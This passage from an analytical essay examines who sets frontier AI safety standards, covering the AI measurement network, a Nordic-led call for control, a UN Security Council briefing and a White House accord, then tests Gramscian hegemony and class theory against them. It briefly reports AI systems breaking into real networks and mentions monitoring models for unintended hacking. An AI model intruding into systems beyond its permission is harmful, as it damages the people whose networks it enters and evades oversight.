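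The paper proposes three models of participation, which could operate side by side. The ratings in the table are the paper's own judgements.

| Participants | Speed of response | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration, including the US, EU, UK and Japan | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
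| The US and China, perhaps with the other Seoul signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| SC 42's worldwide membership | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpreting models |

The first group could agree fairly quickly because its members have similar values, and it could later submit its text to SC 42, but China might reject that text as a rich countries' project. Talks between the US and China would include the two leading AI powers but largely exclude companies, civil society and poorer countries. SC 42 includes far more countries, but it works slowly and usually revises a standard only every five years.

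The ratings are reasonable, except perhaps the low mark for SC 42's expertise. National standards bodies may know little about AI themselves, but they send experts from Microsoft and Huawei. SC 42 has too few experts whose employers have no commercial interest in its decisions.

Ten members, including the EU and Kenya, launched an international network of AI safety institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. The network resembled the first model, although Germany and Italy had no separate seats. In their first joint exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same Meta model and examined how their different methods affected the results. A second exercise covered ten languages, and a third tested AI agents for problems such as fraud and leaks of sensitive information.

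This work is useful for standards because two laboratories can't enforce a common threshold if they get different scores from the same model. For example, if the limit on some dangerous task is 50%, a model that scores 45% with one attempt and 60% with five would pass in a laboratory that allows one attempt and fail in a laboratory that allows five. The exercises helped identify such differences in testing, but they did not produce a formal standard or a shared threshold for release.

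The network dropped "safety institutes" from its name in December 2025 and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name suits the American preference for measurement over regulation and describes the network's output fairly well. Its members still depend on developers for access to unreleased models, and in Britain and the United States that access has been mostly voluntary. An institute that criticises a company too harshly may therefore risk losing access to the next model it wants to test.

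### The call for international control

On 21 September 2026, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched an appeal for international oversight. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) asks companies for mandatory testing before deployment and for independent evaluation. It asks governments to coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds.

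The Finnish text lists 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission. A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) listed the total as 21 countries and the Commission. Another country may have joined, since the appeal remained open, or Finland may have been counted twice because both its president and its prime minister signed.

The developers had made similar proposals first. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) lists Sam Altman and two other OpenAI founders among those who wanted a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to regulate advanced AI. Gizmodo reported that OpenAI later proposed an organisation that could coordinate action, "including slowing frontier development when needed". Støre also compared the proposed body to the IAEA. According to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose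 international body to oversee AI development* (2026), he said that he and Stubb had acted in response to concerns raised by AI company representatives.

The appeal's reference to industry warnings is unusually direct evidence that companies prompted governments to act. It isn't conclusive, because politicians may cite such warnings to make a policy they already want look more urgent. Security breaches may also have prompted the appeal. It mentions AI systems that had broken into real networks, and Australia's prime minister, who signed it, had to explain a breach of his own government's website.

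In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, Matthias Spielkamp of the German campaign group AlgorithmWatch argued that the leaders had accepted the wrong account of the problem. He said society was losing control of the companies, not of a technology. A world agreement would take years to negotiate, he argued, while the EU and the United States could already enforce existing laws on AI and computer intrusion. His point about timing is reasonable, but prosecuting a company after a break-in doesn't establish which tests it should run beforehand.

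The appeal created no agency, thresholds or compulsory tests (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). The United States, China, Britain and France were absent at the launch. Mesazhi's *Njëzet vende propozojnë një organ mbikëqyrës global* also lists India, Japan and South Korea among the absent AI powers. Under Drezner's theory, the appeal in this form could not produce an effective rule, even though the Commission's president signed it.

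### The Security Council briefing

Two days later, France convened a UN Security Council meeting on AI. Altman asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks, and a system for reporting incidents, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Amodei proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted ways for states to verify one another's commitments, and global standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control.

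The firms' home government had already refused to support international control of AI. On 22 September, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that he rejected "any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI. The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reports that his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, repeated this position to the Security Council and said that international bodies should share best practices instead.

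Other governments were divided over who should decide. France wanted common rules within the UN. Britain's foreign secretary said that protecting the public could not be left to technology companies, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). The two countries' absence from the Nordic list therefore did not mean they opposed regulation. China called for stronger regulatory frameworks and cross-border cooperation without endorsing a new body. According to Xinhua's Chinese report, Russia's representative said that states should decide on controls at national level and that any dialogue should take place between governments. That would give companies no formal place in the dialogue. The meeting ended without an agreement (RMF24's *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ*).

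The developers may have risked little by requesting rules that Washington had ruled out the day before. Yoshua Bengio told the council not to accept the companies' claim that they are trapped in a race, which he said resulted from their own choices (Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*). But OpenAI had asked for an international body well before Trump's speech. Amodei also promised that Anthropic would slow down as much as necessary to make each release safe, and two months later the company paused the release of its advanced models. These actions make it harder to dismiss the requests as empty, but they don't show that the companies would accept a foreign inspector's veto.

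One of their requests made progress. The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN amid warnings* reports that the United States and China had discussed notifying each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. After Trump met Xi Jinping that week, the US government announced a channel for these notifications. Amodei had asked for a notification system, but the two governments had begun their talks before he spoke. The channel is close to what *The Role of AI Safety Institutes* suggested for the two countries, except that political leaders arranged it instead of the institutes.

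Kerry and colleagues would probably worry less about the failure to agree on a central body. In their view, AI changes too quickly for one, and overlapping networks can adapt even if some fail. Their main exception is military AI, where they think no wider consensus is possible until the US and China agree. Their approach makes sense for comparing tests or sharing research but is less convincing for a duty to stop, which a careless developer could avoid by moving to a country outside the network.

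### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and leaders from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the four steps each company accepted:

- monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensure that they do not hack systems in unintended ways
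- give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work
- have an independent auditor or evaluator assess the same controls
- appoint an independent board committee to oversee the work and see that problems are fixed

The auditor checks whether a company's controls operate as intended. The accord does not set a level of risk at which the company must withhold a model. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord also has no common government-appointed auditor or single test method, and leaves the companies to establish standards together.

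| | Developers at the Security Council | Nordic-led appeal | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets standards | Governments, through international cooperation | Governments, perhaps later a UN institution | The companies |
| Outside checks | Evaluations that let states verify commitments | Independent evaluators with sufficient access | An independent auditor or evaluator |
| Incidents | International reporting and notification | Shared reporting | No outside reporting among the four steps |
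| Legal force | Some agreements between states | None yet | None |

Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", according to ABP Live's *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord*. Six days earlier, OpenAI's Altman had told the Security Council that the most important decisions could not be left to "labs in San Francisco alone", but OpenAI then signed an agreement that left many of those decisions to itself and five other companies.

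Meta and Nvidia had opposed new regulation, and the accord suited them much better than a federal regulator would have, so the state did not simply defeat the firms. Trump also had his own reasons to avoid a federal regulator, including economic growth and the American lead over China. The public record does not show how much the two companies' lobbying contributed, or who drafted the accord. The result is consistent with Drezner's theory, which predicts that companies will compete for their government's support at home. The theory would have been harder to defend if the developers had obtained binding international standards over Washington's objection.

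Bremmer's view fits the technical details better. The government decided against a binding standard and left the companies to write voluntary ones, which they may do partly through the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Some also act abroad without their government. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, for example, signed the Paris Call in November, although the United States did not. However, a state can take back the authority it leaves to companies, as Washington showed in June when it froze Anthropic's most powerful models with an export-control order.

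Bremmer's claim about who writes the rules would look much stronger if Congress later adopted the companies' standards largely unchanged. If Congress instead added limits that the companies opposed, the months of self-policing would look more like power granted to them temporarily.

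## Hegemony as leadership by consent

Most pledges and laws on frontier AI still let developers decide how much risk is acceptable, even though the US government can take back the authority it leaves to AI companies and the European Commission can refuse a standard they prefer. Perhaps officials, experts and even some critics have come to see the problem much as the companies do. Political theorists who follow Antonio Gramsci use the term "hegemony" for leadership based on this kind of consent.

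### Gramsci's concept

Gramsci (1891–1937) led the Italian Communist Party until Mussolini's government imprisoned him in 1926. In prison he filled notebooks with about 3,000 pages, many of them on the prospects for revolution in western Europe. He argued that the ruling class there had won consent through schools, churches, newspapers and private associations, and did not rely mainly on soldiers and police. These institutions could protect its rule during an economic crisis.

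The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Antonio Gramsci* traces the concept to two older uses. Russian Marxists used "hegemony" for the working class's leadership of allies such as the peasants, and nineteenth-century Italian thinkers used it for gradually winning popular support for the new Italian state. Gramsci combined these uses into a general hypothesis that a class tries to make its rule consensual by extending its leadership across society. The leading class must give up some of its immediate interests to keep other groups on its side.

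Gramsci distinguished three levels of awareness. A group first sees only its own interests, then the economic interests of its whole class, and finally presents those interests in universal terms that other groups can accept. In AI standards, a cloud provider that wants customers to recognise its own certificate is at the first level. Cloud providers that campaign for one management standard in all their markets are at the second. They would have something like hegemony if consumer groups and regulators also came to regard the single standard as good for everyone, and benefited enough from it to keep thinking so.

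People whom Gramsci called intellectuals do much of the work of building consent. He meant anyone whose job is to explain and educate, including managers, technicians and scientists, so the editor of an ISO standard would qualify. Leadership is most secure when its assumptions become "common sense", his term for beliefs that people hold without examining them.

Pass (2019), in *Reexaminando la Conceptualización de la Hegemonía de Antonio Gramsci*, argues that the reading of hegemony as "leadership based upon consent" is a widespread error, because Gramsci thought hegemony had material roots and coercion beneath it. Gramsci's phrase "hegemony protected by the armour of coercion" is good evidence for this view. Hegemony usually works through consent, but force remains available against people who withhold it. AI companies have no police of their own, so any force behind their leadership must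 come from a government or from their customers' lack of alternatives.

### From classes to world order, and then to companies

The Canadian political scientist Robert Cox brought the concept into international relations in a 1983 essay, which later appeared in Spanish as *Gramsci, hegemonía y relaciones internacionales* (Cox, 2016). In 1981, he had described any world order as a combination of material capabilities, ideas and institutions. None of the three simply determines the others, and *Robert W. Cox and Critical Theory of International Relations* emphasises that, for Cox, change could begin in any of them.

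Cox used "hegemony" only for orders that most states could find compatible with their interests, and called the mere supremacy of one state "domination". He thought Britain led a hegemonic order from about 1845 to 1875. Free trade and the gold standard suited British industry, but their supporters presented them as sound policy for everyone, and the British navy could enforce market rules in weaker countries. From 1875 to 1945, rivals challenged Britain and the world economy broke into blocs, so Cox called that period non-hegemonic. The United States then led a new hegemonic order until about 1965.

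He argued that international organisations help to maintain such an order, and he listed five features of their role. They embody rules that help the order expand, are themselves products of it, make its norms look legitimate, recruit elites from poorer countries, and absorb ideas that might threaten it.

ISO fits this list in part. Its standards make it easier to sell across borders, its votes give company drafts some legitimacy, and the new centre in Eswatini shows how a poorer country's officials can come to promote texts that others wrote. But ISO dates from 1947, so today's AI companies did not create it. Today's politics also resemble Cox's period of rival blocs more than his periods of hegemony, because the United States rejects global control of AI and neither it nor China signed the Paris Call. Any hegemony the American developers have is probably not global.

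David Levy and Peter Newell applied the concept to companies in a 2002 article in *Global Environmental Politics* and a 2005 book they edited. In their account, companies in environmental negotiations defend their position by using their money and technology, building alliances and lobby groups, and trying to influence how people describe the problem. A set of rules becomes stable when these economic, organisational and intellectual supports fit together. Companies do not control the process, and weaker groups can make gains if they choose their moment and allies well.

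The climate negotiations show what the idea of hegemony adds to an account based on lobbying alone. In the 1990s many American oil and car companies disputed the science and opposed emission limits through the Global Climate Coalition. In 1997 BP's chief executive publicly accepted the case for precautionary action, and other companies later followed. Much of the industry's effort then went into shaping the response, and companies tended to prefer voluntary measures and emissions trading to taxes. They kept a large part in deciding what to do about the problem, even though environmental groups had won the argument that it existed.

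Levy and Newell's version of hegemony is narrower than Gramsci's because it concerns one industry's leadership on one issue. This makes it better suited to AI standards, since it can be true of the AI industry whether or not the owners of AI companies form a class.

### Dominance, capture and the Brussels effect

Three other explanations are easy to confuse with hegemony because all of them can end with the same rule on paper.

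Realists use "hegemony" to mean dominance by one state. In state-centred theories, a state can dominate weaker countries without their consent if its market or its threats are large enough to make them comply.

Regulatory capture is a narrower concept than hegemony. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often acquire regulation and design it for their own benefit. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss later reserved the term for regulation that is repeatedly directed away from the public interest and towards the industry's by the industry's own intent and action. An agency can be captured even if everyone outside it objects, whereas under hegemony many of those people would agree with the agency.

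Hegemony and capture are hard to tell apart when officials adopt an industry's outlook because they respect its experts, which some scholars call cultural capture. The best way to distinguish them is to check whether groups with no career prospects in the industry also accept its outlook. Civil-society groups objected when the EU Code's drafters moved discrimination to the list of optional risks. If lobbying caused that change, capture is a better description than hegemony.

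The Brussels effect, named by the legal scholar Anu Bradford, works nearly the opposite way. The EU sets a strict rule for its own market, and multinationals apply it worldwide because separate versions of a product cost too much. If a looser version for other countries would save a company €4 million a year in compliance but cost €6 million to maintain, the company will sell the European version everywhere, even if its managers think the rule is foolish. A multinational may also have helped write the European standard it later spreads, so the Brussels effect and company influence can occur together.

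| Explanation | Who leads | Why others go along | Evidence to look for in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance of one state | A government with a large market or coercive power | Refusal costs too much | Countries change their rules after a threat or a trade offer |
| Regulatory capture | An industry, through a public agency | The agency has authority over them | Officials side with companies while outside groups object |
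| Brussels effect | The EU | One version is cheaper than several | Companies apply EU rules where no law requires them |
| Hegemony | A group of companies and their allies | They think the rules serve them too | Unions, rivals and officials defend the companies' framing unprompted |

### The claim about AI

Applied to AI safety norms, the argument has four premises:

1. The leading firms hold the material means to make and test advanced AI.
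2. They present their own interest in certain safety rules as the general interest.
3. Other groups accept this way of seeing the problem.
4. Institutions then turn it into rules that are hard to change.

The firms have the models, the computing power and many of the specialists, but Washington's freeze on Anthropic's most powerful models in June 2026 suggests that their hold on these resources depends on government permission. A Gramscian could answer that leading groups often let others govern. One of Cox's examples is nineteenth-century England, where landowners governed in ways that suited the industrialists because they treated the industrial order as the limit of what they could do. This answer explains why Washington later left the standards to the companies, but it explains the freeze less well, since the companies had no agreed way to get their models released and had to negotiate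 one. The claim that firms hold the key resources is strongest for tests on frontier models, which outsiders can hardly run without the developer's help. Management standards need much less computing power, and the firms' advantage there comes from paying people to attend meetings.

The second premise doesn't depend on companies acting in bad faith, and it would fail if it did. Many people at these companies sincerely worry about dangerous models, and a rule against releasing one would benefit nearly everybody. In Gramsci's theory, a group leads more effectively when it believes what it says and when others do gain from its rules. The important question is which rules count as "safety" and which the companies leave out. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) advises researchers on AI policy to look for the points where corporate and public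 interests diverge, which is a practical way to test the premise. For frontier developers, one such point is who decides whether a release is safe enough.

Bareis and Katzenbach, summarising earlier research, describe the spread of corporate ethics guidelines as a strategic move to escape actual regulation, but add that the guidelines also govern by shaping how people understand AI. Only the second function is close to hegemony, because a company can delay a law by publishing a code of ethics without persuading anyone.

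The third premise is the hardest to establish, because people can comply without agreeing. A small vendor may get an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate only because a customer demands one. Marxists call this "mute compulsion", which Pierce, in *Hegemony After Hegemony, pt. 1*, places alongside coercion and consent. The general public's silence is even weaker evidence of consent, because people who have not been consulted have had little chance to agree. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) considers it far from certain that the public will have democratic influence over a system in which multinationals and private standards bodies are so prominent.

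Some acceptance goes beyond compliance. The Nordic leaders who called for control of frontier models said they were responding to concerns raised by the companies themselves, and researchers outside the companies have often defended the idea of safety frameworks. Gramsci would have paid particular attention to the researchers. *Foundational Challenges* reports that a large majority of AI researchers have received money from big technology companies. It also finds that academics agree too little about AI risks to give policymakers clear, unified guidance. The funding could help companies win researchers' consent, but the disagreement suggests that it has not produced a common view.

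As for the fourth premise, very little about frontier safety looks fixed. Anthropic and OpenAI have rewritten their frameworks, the planned Standards Authority had apparently not launched by early December, and SC 42 has no finished standard on whether to release a model. The division of labour, in which companies set the thresholds and others read the reports, has proved more durable. Gramsci expected law to help settle such arrangements. *Conceptualising Regulatory Change*, which applies his ideas to telecommunications, describes law in his account as a means of shaping society to the changing needs of capitalism. California's law does something similar by making a company's own framework enforceable.

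According to Corporate Europe Observatory, a December 2023 report from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC showed that 35% of CEN's standards were direct adoptions of ISO texts and 81% of CENELEC's were adoptions of IEC texts. The figures cover standards on all subjects, from screws to electrical sockets. They show how widely international standards can be adopted in Europe, whoever wrote them.

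### What the studies of AI companies found

In *The Silicon Valley Effect*, the legal scholar Chinmayi Arun (2025) argues that the most influential AI companies shape law and public debate to protect their business and draw attention away from how their practices harm people. The companies operate through worldwide supply chains and markets, so a strict law in one country may only move a harmful practice to another. Arun criticises scholars who look for remedies in one country at a time and those who treat states as the only actors that spread law abroad. She proposes that states harmonise their laws in the public interest.

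Arun's article is a work of legal theory and does not measure how far anyone has accepted the companies' views. Parts of it also describe something other than hegemony, since a company that overwhelms a weak regulator does not need its consent. Arun drafted the paper in 2023–24, according to the Berkman Klein Center. Her warning that "strong" states are one election away from vulnerability has proved fairly accurate for the United States, although the administration that took office in 2025 refused the federal oversight that several developers wanted.

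*Strategising imaginaries* (Mao, Richter and Katzenbach 2025, in *Big Data & Society*) analysed documents that companies based in China, Germany and the United States produced between 2017 and 2023. It examined them for sociotechnical imaginaries, which are shared pictures of a desirable future that depends on some technology. It found that companies promoted phrases such as "Responsible AI", "Trustworthy AI" and "AI for Good" in their publications and by building networks with other organisations. The paper calls these "hedging" imaginaries because the phrases helped companies manage political differences and regulatory pressure in their own interests.

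This is good evidence for the second premise, and the similarity in companies' language is striking given how different their three governments are. But the study period ended just as the first safety frameworks appeared, so the study is more informative about the earlier vocabulary of AI ethics than about thresholds and release decisions. It also examines only what companies wrote, which readers may have ignored. Mao, Richter and Katzenbach (2024, *Strategising Imaginaries of AI Governance*) went further when they presented the work at a Berlin colloquium, saying that the imaginaries shape public policies that ultimately serve corporate interests. Supporting that claim would also require government documents, preferably drafts from before and after officials met the companies.

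Interviews with the supposed followers can give more direct evidence of consent. Richter, Katzenbach and Zeng, in *Negotiating AI(s) futures*, interviewed people from industry, government, universities, the media and civil society in the same three countries. They found competing visions of AI within each country, which fits a continuing argument better than a settled consensus. Interviews are still limited evidence, because a person may criticise a framing to a researcher but work within it every day, which Gramsci called "contradictory consciousness".

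In the third study, Li tries to connect company activity with results. Li uses process tracing, which means working out what evidence each step of a causal story should have left and then looking for it. Li applies this method to Google, using a theory from research on institutions that distinguishes formal rules, norms and shared ways of thinking. Li concludes that Google and companies like it influence AI governance in all three. They supply the expertise that determines what regulators consider technically feasible, their voluntary practices spread through international forums, and they shape the terms in which others discuss the problem.

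The last of these findings comes closest to hegemony. But Google is the kind of company for which the theory should work best, with its own frontier models, a large policy staff and seats in many of the forums. If Li had found no influence there, that would have been strong evidence against the theory. Li's finding does not show that Cohere or Mistral AI could do the same, and a study of one company cannot show whether officials would have thought differently without any of these companies. Process tracing could help establish whether officials consented if it followed them instead of the company. A memo showing that a regulator dropped an objection after considering Google's argument would be much better evidence of consent than a regulation that uses Google's words.

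### Three places where consent failed

The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 counts against the view that companies lead by consent. Both JTC 21's experts and the European Commission rejected ISO's definition of risk as a basis for complying with the AI Act.

Yet if Corporate Europe Observatory's source is right that nobody in SC 42 had challenged the definition before the dispute, those years may be the best evidence of hegemony in the history of AI standards. The definition's acceptance resembles what Gramsci called common sense, an assumption so ordinary that nobody examines it. A more mundane explanation is that the definition suited voluntary standards on how an organisation manages itself. Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by asking SC 42's members whether they had noticed the problem and thought it unimportant, or had never noticed it.

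The second case concerns fundamental rights. Natalia Giorgi of the European Trade Union Confederation asked how anyone could "technically translate human rights into standards", and said that private organisations should not make decisions about such rights. Charlotte Högberg, an academic, objects that the approach treats social values like any other technical product. Kris Shrishak, who took part in the standards work for years, thinks industry had already won the decisive argument by persuading legislators that a social issue was a technical one.

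Shrishak, who watched the process, comes close to stating the hegemony thesis. But the EU has relied on technical standards to fill in the details of its product laws since 1985, and legislators may simply have chosen a familiar method. Giorgi's organisation rejects the idea that committees should settle questions of rights, yet it works hard in the committee because the decisions are made there. A Gramscian might call this consent to the institution, but it is more natural to call it making the best of a bad situation, since counting reluctant participation as consent would mean finding consent nearly everywhere.

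Companies also disagree publicly on substantive issues. Meta refused to sign the EU Code, and its head joined Nvidia's in opposing new regulation that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were prepared to accept. Cohere's Aidan Gomez called the leading developers a cartel. Levy and Newell's approach can account for a divided industry, since one part of an industry may lead the rest, and BP and its American rivals were also divided over climate change. But the companies that accepted the climate problem gradually drew others after them. In AI, the White House accord of September 2026 moved towards the position of the companies that wanted less regulation, so the safety-minded developers do not yet lead their own industry, even if they lead a bloc.

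### Whether concessions count for or against the theory

Gramsci expected a leading group to make concessions, so a company's defeat on some point does not contradict his theory. He also described *trasformismo*, in which Italian governments brought opposition leaders into their coalitions. Cox extended the concept to ideas, which a dominant coalition can tame by adopting them in a form that suits its own policies.

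The history of safety frameworks could be read as an example of leadership by consent. Companies took up an idea that came partly from METR, wrote the texts themselves, and later removed the strictest promises. They had turned critics' demand for a stop into a policy of continuing with precautions.

The same events also support the opposite interpretation. A few researchers worried about catastrophic risk persuaded some of the world's richest companies to publish limits on their own products, and then saw parts of the idea become law in California and Europe. Gramsci's term for this is a "war of position", in which challengers slowly win ground in civil society before they try to take power. If the companies' success counts as *trasformismo* and the critics' success counts as a war of position, the theory has a term for every outcome, which raises the question of whether any outcome could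 count against it.

The word "hegemony" is part of the difficulty. Pierce quotes the historian Perry Anderson's complaint that it has changed its meaning so often that it is "haunted with ambiguity". Cox saw some of this flexibility as a strength, because Gramsci's concepts become precise only when applied to a particular situation. That is a sensible way to study history, but it gives researchers a lot of freedom to adjust the concept after seeing the result. Gramsci's writings offer limited help, because he was less interested in passive prediction than in political action.

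Gramsci and Cox both identified cases of rule without consent, however. Gramsci thought the industrialists of northern Italy had failed to win hegemony because they never brought the southern peasants into their project, and Cox found no world hegemony in the seventy years before 1945. The theory becomes testable for AI if its supporters say beforehand which interests a leading company can give up and which are vital to its leadership. For a frontier developer, the power to decide whether and when to release a model is a reasonable candidate for a vital interest.

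Suppose hegemony and ordinary bargaining between interest groups start as equally likely explanations, and each makes the following outcomes of a dispute more or less probable. The figures are invented.

| Outcome of a dispute | Probability under hegemony | Probability under ordinary bargaining |
|---|---|---|
| Companies get everything they want | 30% | 20% |
| Companies concede something minor | 60% | 40% |
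| Companies lose a vital interest | 10% | 40% |

After a minor concession, the probability of hegemony rises from 50% to 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.4) = 60%. After a vital loss, it falls to 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.4) = 20%. Concessions can therefore support the theory only slightly, because bargaining produces them too. The calculation fails if a supporter of the theory waits for the result and then decides that whatever the companies lost was never vital, because then no result would count as a vital loss and no dispute could weaken the theory.

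EN 18286 looks like a minor concession on this scale, because most companies could adapt the ISO/IEC 42001 systems they already had. Anthropic also gave up little by supporting California's law. Dario Amodei's call for a federal agency that could block unsafe models is much harder for the theory to explain, because he offered to give up exactly the power that the theory expects a leading developer to defend. He may have expected the agency to restrain his rivals more than Anthropic, and Anthropic gives up nothing until Congress accepts the offer. But supporters of the theory who explain his proposal this way should also say what he could have proposed that would have counted against the theory.

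### Observations that would count against the claim

Some evidence would damage the claim however generously one reads Gramsci, and researchers or journalists could plausibly obtain most of it:

- A legislature gives a public body the power to set risk thresholds and block a release, most leading developers oppose the law, and the power survives its first use against one of them.
- National delegates say in confidential interviews that they voted for texts they disagreed with because they lacked the staff to contest them. This would point to unequal resources and compulsion, even if the companies won every vote.
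- Governments that can test frontier models without a developer's help choose limits well outside those in the companies' frameworks, and most unions, consumer groups and independent researchers support them.
- Committee minutes or drafts of the Seoul commitments show that officials and outside experts usually proposed the main safety rules, and that the leading companies resisted them until a deadline or a threat of legislation made them give way.

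## Class analysis of AI firms and its limits

An account of hegemony has to identify who leads. For Levy and Newell, the leader can be a single industry, but Gramsci was thinking of a class, and some sociologists believe that a capitalist class now exists worldwide. If they are right, companies that compete fiercely could still push safety norms in the same direction, because their owners want much the same things from governments.

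### The transnational capitalist class

Sklair's *The Transnational Capitalist Class and the Discourse of Globalization* divides this class into four parts, which he calls fractions:

- the owners and controllers of transnational corporations and their local affiliates
- bureaucrats and politicians who promote globalisation
- professionals who promote it
- "consumerist elites", meaning merchants and the media

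Sklair, a British sociologist, includes officials and professionals in the transnational capitalist class, although they may own little capital, because their work serves companies that operate worldwide. He accepts that the fractions of this class sometimes disagree, and that some capitalists with local businesses oppose capitalist globalization.

His description of the professionals is a good fit for standards work. Their technical job is to create and run systems that compare organisations with "world best practice", and their ideological job is to convince people that such comparisons are the best measure of success. An auditor who certifies companies against ISO/IEC 42001 does the technical job, and a consultant who tells boards they can't compete without a certificate does some of the ideological work. But a trade-union expert in JTC 21 also compares companies with good practice, so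 making such comparisons doesn't by itself show whose interests a professional serves.

William Robinson and Jerry Harris developed a more political version in *Towards a Global Ruling Class?* (2000). According to Carroll's *Rethinking the Transnational Capitalist Class*, they found factions within the transnational capitalist class pursuing three projects for the world economy, which he labels free-market, structural and regulatory. Robinson also believes that a "transnational state" is forming out of bodies such as the WTO and the parts of national governments that the class has captured.

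William Carroll, a Canadian sociologist, is more cautious. He points out that a state needs a monopoly of force and a fairly unified chain of command, while the WTO mostly exercises powers that national governments delegate to it. ISO, whose standards no country has to adopt, is even less like a state.

Carroll relies on the Marxist distinction between a class "in itself", whose members share an economic position, and a class "for itself", whose members also recognise a common interest and can act on it together. He thinks the economic basis for a transnational capitalist class is well established, but that as a class for itself it "is not yet made".

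### How a class differs from an industry, an elite and an interest group

| Group | What its members share | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Class | An economic position, above all whether they live by owning capital or by selling their labour | Large shareholders in Nvidia, Amazon and Walmart |
| Industry | A market in which their companies sell | OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Mistral AI |
| Elite | Power, whatever its source | A chief executive, an EU commissioner and the chair of SC 42 |
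| Interest group | An organised demand | The Frontier Model Forum, or a trade-union federation |

Evidence that AI firms act as an industry is often weak evidence that they act as a class. When cloud providers all want Europe to accept ISO/IEC 42001, they are acting as an industry. A class would also include capitalists who only buy AI, so evidence of a class acting together would have to show these buyers siding with the sellers on questions where the two could easily disagree.

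The July 2025 request for a two-year pause in parts of the EU AI Act comes close to this. The heads of Airbus, BNP Paribas and the supermarket chain Carrefour signed it alongside Mistral AI. But the Act also puts duties on companies that use high-risk systems, so each signatory had its own reason to want a delay. A better test would be a rule that protects business customers at the AI developers' expense, such as strict liability for a faulty model. If the customers opposed that too, their class would explain their position better than their industry does.

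### What shared directors show

Sociologists have tested the thesis by looking at who sits on company boards. Two boards "interlock" when they share a director. Directors who meet regularly can exchange views and come to trust one another, so interlocks between companies in different countries are a rough measure of how far a class can organise across borders.

*The global corporate elite after the financial crisis* compares samples of 176 of the world's largest companies over almost four decades (Heemskerk, Fennema and Carroll, 2016).

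| | 1976 | 1996 | 2006 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interlocks within countries | 459 | 377 | 216 | 177 |
| Interlocks between countries | 100 | 95 | 106 | 79 |
| Share between countries | 18% | 20% | 33% | 31% |

The researchers interpreted the rising share as a shift from a national to a transnational elite. They also asked whether the 2008 financial crisis had driven capitalists back to their own countries, as the sociologist Fred Block had predicted in a critique of Robinson, and concluded that it had not.

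However, the transnational share rose because national ties disappeared. There were fewer interlocks between countries in 2013 than in 1976. If national interlocks had stayed at 459, the transnational share in 2013 would have been 79 out of 538, or 15%, lower than in 1976. Corporate governance reforms had encouraged directors to sit on fewer boards. Most cross-border ties survived this decline, which is some evidence that companies valued them, but it doesn't show that the elite became better connected across borders.

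The ties also cover only part of the world. By 2013, 91% of the transnational interlocks were among European and American companies. The sample reserved only five of its 176 places for companies from what the researchers called the semi-periphery, so it provided little evidence about China. *Transnationalists and national networkers in the global corporate elite* (2009) found that directors with posts in several countries had gained prominence among the 500 largest companies, but that nationally based directors remained the "backbone" of the network. Burris and Staples (2012) described the results of such studies as mixed.

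Board seats are probably a poor measure of the ties between AI companies. American antitrust law has restricted board interlocks between competitors since 1914, and Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in 2024 while regulators were examining the partnership. The companies' closest ties are investments and contracts for computing power.

### Rikap's theory of intellectual monopoly

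The economist Cecilia Rikap studies these ties, and her work is the strongest recent case for treating a few AI companies as rulers of the economy. Older monopolists tried to own their whole supply chain. Christiaens explains in *Big Tech and the rise of intellectual monopolies* that, in Rikap's account, today's giants instead coordinate organisations that are nominally independent but subordinate to them.

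According to Common Wealth's *Dynamics of Corporate Governance Beyond Ownership in AI*, universities, start-ups and volunteer programmers help to produce knowledge, and users supply data, but only a few companies hold the pieces needed to combine these contributions. They protect those pieces through secrecy and intellectual property, so everyone else has to pay for access. Rikap calls the extra profit an "intellectual rent" and the companies that can keep collecting it intellectual monopolies.

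Amazon, Microsoft and Google control about 65% of the global cloud computing market. They also supplied two-thirds of the $27 billion that AI start-ups raised in 2023, and some of that money comes back to them. If a cloud company invests $1 billion in a start-up that spends $700 million of it renting the investor's computers, the investor gets a stake in the start-up, early knowledge of its work and $700 million in revenue.

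The companies also influence research. Some academics work for them part-time while keeping their university posts. Google supplied nine of the 39 members of the organising committee of NeurIPS, the main machine-learning conference. These figures show a strong presence, but they do not establish the report's conclusion that Big Tech controls AI "everywhere you look", since the other 30 committee members did not work for Google.

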